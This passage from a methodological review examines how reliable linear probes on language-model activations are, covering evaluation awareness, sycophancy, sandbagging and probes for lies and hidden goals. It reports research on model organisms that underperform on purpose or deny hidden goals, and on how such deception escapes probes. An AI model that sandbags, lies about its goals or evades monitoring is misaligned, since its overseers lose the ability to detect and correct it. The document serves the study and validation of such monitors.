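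The directions differ almost as much as the trends. Across ten models, two directions built from the same prompt pair on different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, so they were nearly identical. Two directions from different prompt pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the pairs have something in common. Noël estimates that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all pairs, while 39.9% is specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing.

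More task texts wouldn't make these directions more similar, because a single text already recovers a pair's direction almost exactly (cosine 0.9925). That holds only for Noël's method, which keeps the framing fixed within each pair. The questions Manek released vary in wording, and a direction built from a single question had a cosine of only 0.138.

Truth probes show a similar dependence on wording. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two directions were nearly at right angles. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned, so asking the model to judge the statement changed the direction much more than rephrasing the question did.

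### Tokens and text processing

Averaging over all tokens dilutes a signal that appears in only a few, while taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. No option is best for every concept. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in sentences, and the maximum for social and governance content.

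Testing probes on data from the same source as their training data may not reveal which processing choice is better. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers, and graded them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the training and test data came from the same source, probes that averaged over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 and probes that used only the last token scored 0.57. When the probes had been trained on a different task, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09, respectively.

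Researchers can build a direction from one set of tokens and use it to score another. Manek built directions at the answer token but averaged scores over the whole prompt. Because of this difference, Manek warns that a higher score can't be taken to mean "more like an evaluation". The result shows only how well the two kinds of prompt separate.

Papers often omit smaller processing details that also change the score. Chaudhary and colleagues tested one model with three chat templates (the formatting that marks who is speaking) and got a much higher peak AUROC with the default one. Noël found that line endings alone could reverse the sign of a main result. Saving the prompts to a spreadsheet format had changed the invisible characters at the ends of lines, which changed the tokens.

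Noël measured the effect of such details by writing 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fitted the published description. They differed in which layers they searched, which tokens they dropped, whether they shortened long prompts and how they encoded line endings. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other source. Two careful teams following the same published description could therefore get quite different scores.

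### The layer

The best layer depends on the concept, and a high score at one layer doesn't show that the concept is represented there. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues' probes separated simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they ranked nearly every true negation below the false ones. The early probes responded to a combination of truth and sentence form, and one direction worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. For arithmetic, probes could separate true statements from false ones only at much later layers.

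The last layer is a common default, but using it is risky. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, it scored only slightly lower than a middle layer on familiar data (0.52 against 0.58), but on a different task it scored −0.05 while the middle layer scored 0.25.

Choosing a layer on the test data is circular, so Bajwa and Poesio used cross-validation on the training data alone and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the whole layer selection within each of 50 splits of the data. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but only 16 times, followed by layer 29 with 13. Neighboring layers scored about equally well, so the choice of layer is much less stable than the best score. The range of layers with similar scores can be wide. For one set of questions in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*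 (2026), the AUROC in two models stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three-eighths of the way through the layers to the last one.

The rule for choosing a probe's layer should match how someone will use the probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook language and tested them on other styles. AUROC dropped by an average of 0.095 with the best layer for each style, but by 0.160 with one layer chosen using textbook language alone. Someone who doesn't know what style users will write in should expect the larger drop.

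### What a meaningless direction scores

The summary statistic in Noël's table is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, in either direction, so 0.35 counts the same as 0.65. Even a useless direction will therefore usually score above zero. For example, a useless direction with AUROCs of 0.47, 0.56 and 0.41 at three layers averages 0.48, close to chance, but scores 0.09. With 24 to 36 layers to search, it can score considerably higher, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with what a direction with no relevant content gets from the same procedure.

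Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this kind of comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar can't predict these labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

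| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network matched the linear probe on real labels, but it learned random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read there, but the second was more selective.

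*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption, used in control tasks, that control accuracy comes entirely from the probe. The probing method it proposes reached 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The random labels in a control also have to preserve any pattern that could explain a probe's success without the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed for whether an activation taken from a chain of reasoning would help a model recover an answer. Earlier activations helped more often, so one of its controls shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still beat that control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

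A difference-of-means direction built on separate examples can't memorize the test prompts, so Noël randomized how the direction was built instead. For each question pair in Manek's released set, Noël chose at random which answer's activation to subtract from the other. Averaging these differences gave a content-free direction, which Noël scored with the same prompts, tokens, layers and statistic as a real one. Noël repeated this 200 times to see how much the result varied.

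The content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code includes two ways of formatting the prompts and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers. For the 7B model, the published score of 0.190 was below the content-free average with both formats (0.220 and 0.203). For the 0.5B model, the published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the content-free average with one format and barely above it with the other. No model's published score was two standard deviations above the content-free average with both formats.

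Nguyen and colleagues also tested random directions, which reached an AUROC of only 0.517, against 0.816 for their preferred probe. But they searched 80 layers to find where the real probe did best, then tested the random directions at that layer. A fair control would have searched the same 80 layers for the random directions. These might still have scored clearly lower, since the content-free averages quoted above correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.72, though those averages come from much smaller models.

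Meaningless directions do so well because the benchmark's testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its deployment prompts are real users' requests. Their activations differ in so many ways that almost any direction picks up part of the difference. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" pointed to testing, and words like "write" and "message" pointed to deployment. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness, though the classifier's score isn't directly comparable with the probes' because it was trained on the benchmark's own labels, which the probes never used. Format can dominate on other data too. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that a standard probe flagged 94.5% of ordinary requests rewritten as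 benchmark questions.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

If different prompts give different scores, the obvious remedy is to average over several. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, helps work out how many. It treats each choice about how to measure as a source of variation, called a facet, and estimates how much each facet contributes to the variance in scores. In Noël's main analysis, the facets were the prompt pair and the items, which Noël divided into four blocks. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models' average scores accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

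The generalizability coefficient, written Eρ², estimates how reliably a set of measurements would rank the models. It runs from 0 to 1:

Eρ² = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

- M is the variance between the models' average scores, which is what the researcher wants to detect.
- P is the variance that arises because different prompt pairs favor different models. Averaging over k prompt pairs divides it by k.
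- I is the same for items: some blocks favor one model and some another. Averaging over n blocks divides it by n.
- R is the remaining variance, which shrinks with both.

If a prompt pair raises every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same, so the formula leaves out that shift. The shift does matter when reporting a model's score as an absolute level. A second coefficient, Φ, counts such shifts as error, so it is never higher than Eρ².

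The earlier table gives an example of P. The 7B model is ahead of the 0.5B model by 0.047 with the agent framing but behind it by 0.054 with the private-chat framing. Adding more items would measure each gap more precisely but would not resolve the conflict between them.

For one prompt pair and one sample of items, as in current practice, Noël estimates Eρ² at 0.018 and Φ at 0.014. The published estimates imply that if M is 1, P is about 46 and I is about 3.4. With one prompt pair and unlimited items, I and R drop out but P remains, so Eρ² can't rise above 1/(1 + 46), or about 0.021. With unlimited prompt pairs and the original four blocks of items, P and R drop out, and Eρ² can't rise above 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54 (Noël gives 0.541). Adding prompt pairs can therefore raise Eρ² far more than adding items, but with four blocks of items, even unlimited prompt pairs leave it below 0.80,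 a conventional standard for reliability.

Noël's recommendation of about nine prompt pairs depends on the more generous assumption that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102, while the same four models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. Much of the published span may come from the choice of prompt, so nine is best treated as a minimum. OLMo-2 gives some independent support for the recommendation. Its models differed more, and the same formula gave ten pairs without any assumption about the size of the differences.

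The 36 pairs also aren't independent, because they reuse the same six framings of each kind. Noël got a coefficient of 0.629 for the full set when treating the pairs as independent, but 0.257 when accounting for the six-by-six design. Based on the second analysis, a researcher would need 56 evaluation framings to reach 0.80, even on the generous assumption. Noël therefore recommends varying both sides of the contrast and publishing the score for every pair, because an average would hide the disagreement between pairs.

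Repeating a measurement under the same conditions can give false confidence. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated ratings from language-model judges. Five runs with the same judge and prompt agreed closely, at 0.93 out of a possible 1. But the generalizability coefficient, Eρ², was only 0.74 for one run and 0.78 for the average of five, because repeating runs with the same judge and prompt doesn't average out the differences between judges and prompts. With four ratings spread over two judges and two prompts, Eρ² was 0.88.

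A high coefficient still isn't evidence of validity. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all the simulated judges, and because they shared it, the formula counted it as real variation between answers. Something similar happened when Noël, in a separate analysis of seven models, expressed each model's score relative to its content-free directions. Eρ² rose from 0.123 to 0.484, but two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below the content-free average, so the more reliable score partly measured how far the real directions fell short of content-free ones.

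### Which published claims survived

Noël could reanalyze the two studies of model size because both had released their data. Chaudhary and colleagues' main result, that the score rises with size, still held after the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models often have more layers, so taking the best layer might inflate their scores more. After Noël subtracted an estimate of this inflation, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small effect in a different scaling study, where choosing the peak layer added 0.001 to 0.019 to accuracy and the gain wasn't consistently larger for deeper models.

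The correction doesn't address the choice of prompts. Noël didn't score content-free directions for Chaudhary and colleagues' models, which would have meant running all 15. In the released data, two score files also have their layers and items in the opposite order from the rest. Noël could reproduce the published figure only by using those files unchanged, and the sign of the relationship with model size depends on which order was intended.

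Manek's main claim, that the layer with the highest AUROC moves from late in small models to early in large ones, did not hold up as well. The curve of AUROC by layer is nearly flat at the top, so a slightly different sample of test prompts can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the prompts, the peak moved across 26% of the model's layers in the median case and up to 83%. The shift may be real, but the position of the peak can't establish it. Noël suggests reporting how often each layer has the highest AUROC, instead of only the top layer.

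Noël attributes the studies' disagreement about size to the choice of prompts, since one design can produce both signs. This means neither sign can be assumed to hold for models in general, but it doesn't show what caused this disagreement. Both studies describe a set of 203 synthetic question pairs, apparently the same one from Nguyen and colleagues' work. The two studies tested different generations of models and may have formatted the prompts differently, and either difference could explain the conflict.

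Prompt choice also weakens one of Chaudhary and colleagues' reasons for leaving Qwen models out of their main analysis. They suspected contamination, meaning that the models' training data included test material, partly because the Qwen scores didn't rise with model size. Contamination should affect a model's scores whichever prompt pair a researcher uses. But in Noël's data, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones with 18 of the 36 pairs, so the pattern alone isn't enough evidence of contamination.

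Noël's own figures need the same caution. The main variance estimates, including the 0.8% and the limits of 0.021 and 0.541, come from four models in one family, none larger than 7 billion parameters. In the other two families, differences between models accounted for more of the variance, 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, and Eρ² for a single prompt pair reached 0.263 in OLMo-2. In every family, though, the gaps between models changed with the prompt pair by more than the models differed on average, and no family came near an Eρ² of 0.80. Noël also wrote the 36 pairs for the experiment instead of sampling them from published work, so the prompts researchers use might vary less.

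## Checking that the score follows the behavior and not something correlated with it

A probe can rank every held-out example correctly while its score partly measures something else, as Ayal Klein proves in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Suppose a probe should score whether a restaurant review praises the service. The target, T, is 1 for praise and 0 for complaint. The reviewer's opinion of the food, N, also ranges from 0 to 1. It is a nuisance, meaning an attribute other than the target that may affect the score. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. The second probe gives reviews that praise the service at least 1 and reviews that complain about it at most α, which is less than 1, so both scores have an AUROC of 1.

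With α = 0.5, the four kinds of review score as follows.

| Review | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

If someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, from complaint to praise, the second score rises by 0.5 and the first doesn't change. Two restaurants with equally good service but different food would average 1.5 and 1 on the second score, and anyone who trusted its AUROC would report a difference in service that doesn't exist. The AUROC starts to fall only when α exceeds 1, because a review with bad service and good food then outscores one with good service and bad food. A perfect AUROC therefore rules out only the case where food affects the score more than service does.

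### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long had to validate measures of things they can't observe directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new measure needs two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure doesn't simply track another trait that is supposed to be different.

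A classic failure is a social intelligence test from the 1930s. Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching subtest in a test of general mental alertness. The scores therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability. Benchmarks for language models can fail in a similar way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that some statistical estimates of models' capabilities were largely proxies for model size.

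A score can also reflect the method of measurement more than what it is meant to measure. In an animal study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself (0.83 and 0.92). Two probes fitted on the same prompts at the same layer also share a method, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one tracks the behavior.

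Success on kinds of deception missing from its training data would be better convergent evidence for a deception probe. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran this test on language models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied. These detectors aren't activation probes, but they face the same difficulty. Their AUROC was 0.95 on the types of lie used in training and 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, and they transferred best between superficially similar lies. A probe can also miss deception because of the target chosen for it. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, examines probes that detect false statements, which may miss a model that deceives by saying something true but misleading. Such a probe may detect falsehoods well, but "deception score" is too broad a name for its output.

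### Editing only the nuisance

Discriminant evidence is harder to get when the target and the nuisance really do go together. Restaurants with good service often have good food, so even a perfect service score will correlate with opinions of the food. The useful test is whether the score still depends on the food when the service stays the same. Klein tests this by editing texts and leaving the language model alone:

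1. Name a plausible nuisance, and label texts for both the target and the nuisance.
2. Edit each text to change only the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, Klein used edits by crowd workers. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped first names, pronouns and gendered nouns.
3. Filter the edits. Two language-model judges compare each pair of texts without knowing which is the original or what should have changed. The pair stays only if both judges find the target unchanged and the nuisance changed, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency.
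4. Make placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and so change neither attribute. These show how far the score moves when someone merely rewords a text.
5. Average the change in score over the nuisance edits, and divide it by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes.

A result of 0 means no net shift, and a result of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class does. If all four kinds of review in the example above are equally common, the gap is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, so the shift is 0.5. If good food came with good service 90% of the time, and bad food with bad service equally often, the gap would grow to 1.45 − 0.05 = 1.4. The shift would fall to 0.36, although the score would depend on food exactly as before. Klein avoids this by computing the gap on texts in which target and nuisance are uncorrelated.

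Repetition of the user's claim is an obvious possible confound for a sycophancy probe. To test for this, an editor could change "You're right, Sydney is the capital of Australia" to "You're right about that", which is equally sycophantic but no longer repeats the claim. If this edit lowers the score much closer to the scores of candid replies, and a placebo edit doesn't, the probe is partly detecting repetition.

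### Accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein built 70 probes for each of four pairs of target and nuisance, using three common methods at seven layers of two models. In the training data, the nuisance matched the target 90% of the time. This is close to the natural rate in the biographies, where 85% of surgeons were men and 91% of nurses were women, and somewhat above the natural rate in the restaurant reviews. The table gives the range of shifts among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

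| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen) | Shift, Qwen2.5-7B | Shift, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

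With some of the Qwen probes, changing a review's opinion of the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the classes, but they were smaller than the crowd workers' rewrites, so they are an imperfect comparison for the restaurant reviews.

A probe's accuracy didn't reliably predict its sensitivity. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting. Convergent evidence didn't identify the sensitive probes either. When crowd workers rewrote the opinion of the service, every restaurant probe near the top in AUROC responded fully, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, whether or not it also responded to food.

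The training data caused most of the problem. First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive product reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made both equally correlated with sentiment in the training data, probes relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. The way examples are collected can therefore make a score depend on a feature that has no natural connection with the target.

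When Klein trained the probes on data with no correlation, the average shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for the accurate probes in the biographies and product reviews. In the restaurant reviews, it was still 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen. Increases and decreases in individual scores partly cancelled, so the median Qwen probe had a net shift of 0.07 but an average absolute shift of 0.25. The directions for service and food also lay close together in the activations, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so balanced examples couldn't fully separate them. A probe like this might compare averages over many reviews fairly but still misjudge individual reviews.

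Removing the correlation also lowered the best Qwen AUROC for service from 0.966 to 0.924. When food and service are correlated in the test data too, a probe gains accuracy by using both, so the drop doesn't mean that the probes became worse at detecting service. Ordinary held-out testing can therefore reward a service probe for relying on food, which is the dependence a researcher wants to avoid.

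Klein also tested probes on comments labeled for toxicity, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. After training on data where these mentions correlated with toxicity, the most accurate probes had overall AUROCs above 0.93, but they tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. The judges rejected most of the edits, often because naming a different group changed what the comment claimed. The shifts measured from the edits are therefore less certain than the reversed ranking, which doesn't depend on them.

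### The cost of a less sensitive probe

Researchers who can't write good edits can still use nuisance labels to choose a better probe. One of Klein's rules is to pick the probe with the highest AUROC on conflicting cases, such as good service with bad food and bad service with good food. Researchers can also change the probe itself. Klein compared texts with and without the nuisance inside each target class, removed the resulting directions from the activations, and trained a classifier on what remained.

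The next table shows the average shift for the Qwen probes that each rule selected on development data, with the change in test AUROC in parentheses.

| Nuisance | Highest AUROC | Best on conflicting cases | Same rule, with nuisance-erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of food | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| First-person wording | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
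| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |

These are very small losses of accuracy for large reductions in sensitivity, so a researcher who has nuisance labels has little reason to choose a probe by AUROC alone. The loss was larger for the toxicity probes, up to 0.036 when the erased probes were available.

Success on conflicting cases doesn't validate a score. Every text in that set has either T = 1 and N = 0 or T = 0 and N = 1, so a score of −N would rank them perfectly without measuring the target at all. The score T + 0.5N would also pass, giving 1 for good service and 0.5 for bad. The rule works in practice because real scores are noisy, so a smaller gap between the classes leads to more mistakes.

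The size of the shifts also depends on the judges. Only the restaurant reviews had labels from crowd workers, which confirmed 94% of the edits that both judges accepted and 83% of all the edits the judges saw. But the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. For the accurate Qwen probes, the shifts ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 with the accepted edits and from 0.61 to 1.15 with all of them. The ranking of probes hardly changed, so Klein's comparison between probes is more reliable than any single figure. The comparison covers only linear probes in two models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a probe that passes the test for one nuisance variable may still respond to another that nobody has identified.

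### When the target and the nuisance never separate

All of these methods need some examples in which the target and the nuisance disagree. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had no such examples when they trained a probe to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B, because the questions for each type came from a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate. They then used regression to remove from the activations whatever the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for chance, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format.

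Neither the probe's 100% accuracy nor its fall to chance is evidence about whether the model represents types of reasoning. The probe could have reached 100% by recognizing the benchmark. Each benchmark supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so the source and the label carried the same information. Removing what the source predicts therefore makes the three groups' average activations nearly identical, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. Even a probe that truly recognized deduction would have dropped to chance, so the evaluation is circular and favors the skeptical answer. No analysis could determine whether the probe recognized the reasoning or the benchmark unless the data included different types of reasoning in the same format.

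With less extreme data, a classifier that reads only the text gives a useful baseline, as it did for the surface cues in the evaluation-awareness test set. This baseline is most informative on examples with misleading surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes identified the targeted attribute correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text-only methods, so the probes used more than the cues available to those methods.

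The baseline's input should include all the text the model has processed when the probe's activations are taken. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision beat a text classifier only modestly before the model reasoned, but substantially afterwards. The classifier was trained on the input text, whereas activations taken after the reasoning can also reflect words in the reasoning. Training a classifier on both the input and the reasoning would show how much of the later advantage came from those words.

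### Removing the evidence from the text

If a system prompt tells a model to answer badly, a probe can detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from that instruction. Researchers normally hide such text when they test output judges, because it gives away the answer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* applies the same rule to probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behavior, such as system prompts and chains of reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

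They also trained model organisms (models built to have a particular behavior so that researchers can study it) whose outputs never mention the behavior. On these models, AUROC for bias fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58, and AUROC for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is practically chance. Anyone who expected the original sandbagging probe to catch a model that doesn't mention its underperformance would have been badly misled.

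The low scores don't prove that nothing in the activations distinguishes sandbagging. A model following an instruction to answer badly may represent the right answer and the instruction to avoid it, while a model trained to answer badly may no longer represent either, in which case a low score is correct. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving raise a related problem with lie detection. They found that many existing model organisms had never been checked to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said, and that many did not.

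Deleting words can also change more than the experimenter intended. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious requests fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed highly predictive words. That is far below chance, so the remaining text must have led the probes to usually score harmless requests above malicious ones. The paper proposes a cleaner test that pairs malicious and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. This is the counterpart of a nuisance edit, since it changes the target property while keeping the wording nearly the same.

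### Emotion without emotion words

Probes for emotion have a milder version of the problem, because their training texts usually name the emotion. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that each suggest one of eight emotions without using any emotion words. One conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. Keeman used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to compare these scenes with 80 ordinary texts containing phrases such as "I was devastated".

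| Eight-emotion probe | AUROC, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on texts with emotion words | 0.999–1.000 |
| Trained and tested on scenes without them | 0.933–0.989 |
| Trained on texts with emotion words, tested on scenes | 0.809–0.943 |
| Trained on scenes, tested on texts with emotion words | 0.924–0.961 |

Keeman emphasizes the small drop of 1 to 7% between the first two rows, which shows that the activations still carry information about the emotion when the keywords are gone. The third row is more relevant to someone who already has a probe trained on ordinary emotional text. The loss there is larger, especially in the 1-billion-parameter models, evidently because the probe had learned to rely partly on keywords. It still did much better than chance, so it wasn't relying on keywords alone.

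A simpler probe, which detected whether a scene was emotional at all, reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first 38% of the layers in every model. To check that the probe wasn't responding to vivid writing, Keeman scored 24 equally detailed neutral stories, and it classified none as emotional. A perfect score at an early layer is still suspicious, because a difference in wording can produce one. When *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) deliberately gave two classes of messages different opening words, a probe was 100% accurate at every layer tested, including an early one. This control is worth copying because it shows how a probe scores in a given set-up when the wording gives away the class.

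Keeman's check for leftover cues searched only for words on fixed lists of emotional terms, so it would have missed a word such as "urn". Each emotion appeared in three topics, which should help, but the cross-validation didn't hold out whole topics, so a probe could have learned which topics went with which emotion. Testing whether a probe can detect grief in a topic excluded from its training would provide stronger evidence. A separate test of whether activations grouped by emotion across topics found nothing significant in 48 comparisons, but it had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed. Keeman also wrote all the scenes alone, and no independent panel confirmed which emotions they suggest.

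### When a probe should read the text

A probe that flags requests for help with a weapon should respond to the words of the request, because those words make the request dangerous. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* distinguishes cases by whether the output text is enough to judge them. It describes probes as highly reasonable for tasks such as jailbreak detection, but much harder to evaluate for internal deception.

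Even when the text settles the label, some of its features are nuisances. A weapons probe shouldn't score a request higher because it is long or contains a spelling mistake. Other features are harder to classify. Negation was a nuisance in Klein's product reviews, but people also use it to express opinions, and changing "not good" to "bad" can make a review harsher. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged that 12 to 22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. A change in the sentiment score after such an edit may therefore be correct.

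In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of false statement. A falsehood is contextual if the transcript alone exposes it, as when a model misreports a tool result from a few lines earlier. It is introspective if the label depends on what the particular model believes. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labeled for contextual falsehoods, which a probe should detect from the text, and then tested whether the probes also worked on introspective ones.

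In the cleanest case, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. Their transcripts had the same structure and omitted the reasoning. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. No text-only classifier could do this, but the organisms also had different weights, so their activations could have differed for reasons unrelated to lying. A second test compared denials within each organism, some about its own goal and some about goals it didn't have. This keeps the weights fixed but lets the wording of the goal vary. Neither test alone rules out every confound, but explaining success on both would require two different artifacts.

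In the second test, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. A much simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of its possible replies. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the probe had a median of 0.908. So the probe detected something that wasn't apparent from the transcript, but on these organisms it had no clear advantage over asking the model.

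Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics organism may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 in a further test, once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior. The explanation is plausible, but if researchers could offer it after every low score, no result could count against the probe. They can avoid this by establishing what the model believes before they score it. Cooney and colleagues did so for 13 model organisms by verifying the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

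## Comparing the probe with judges of the output

An output judge can't detect a state that never affects the text. When a probe detects a state, its score doesn't show whether that state reached the output, because later layers still process the activation before the model selects each word.

Whether to rely on the probe or on judges of the output depends on the claim. A claim that a model flatters its users is about its replies, so a high probe score can't outweigh replies that contain no flattery. The same goes for a claim that training has made a model less sycophantic. But if the claim is that a model registers a user's mistake while agreeing with it, the reply may read the same whether or not the model registers the mistake. Only an internal measure can help in that case, provided somebody has validated it on cases where the model's belief is known.

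Output measures can also miss a change in behavior. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, a willingness to let people change it. The steered model chose "Yes" when they asked it to authorize a more formal tone and offered two answers, but without the options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization. Testing a claim about ordinary conversation therefore requires open-ended replies.

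In another example, they steered the model towards short-sighted choices and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model chose to wait, so a judge reading that reply would have reported that the steering failed. But at the word that stated its choice, the model had given "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39, while "immediate" wasn't among the unsteered model's ten most likely words. A judge would need many sampled replies to the same prompt to detect this shift. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly, but that is still a measure of output.

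### A personality score from activations

One argument for internal scores is that questionnaires and judges give unstable results when the wording changes. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose an alternative called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). It scores a model on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The procedure for one trait is as follows:

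1. Have the model answer a set of questions under three instructions, one that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral.
2. Average the activations over the replies to each instruction, giving h₊ (promoting), h₋ (discouraging) and h₀ (neutral).
3. Have a language-model judge score the promoting and discouraging replies from 0 to 100. The two averages, s₊ and s₋, are the anchors.
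4. Calculate how far the neutral activations lie along the line from h₋ to h₊. This weight is w = (h₀ − h₋)·(h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|². Replace a negative weight with 0, and a weight above 1 with 1.
5. Calculate the score, s₋ + w(s₊ − s₋).

For extraversion in Qwen2.5-7B, the anchors were 15.0 and 75.5 and the score was 42.9, which gives a weight of about 0.46, so the neutral replies were slightly closer to the introverted end.

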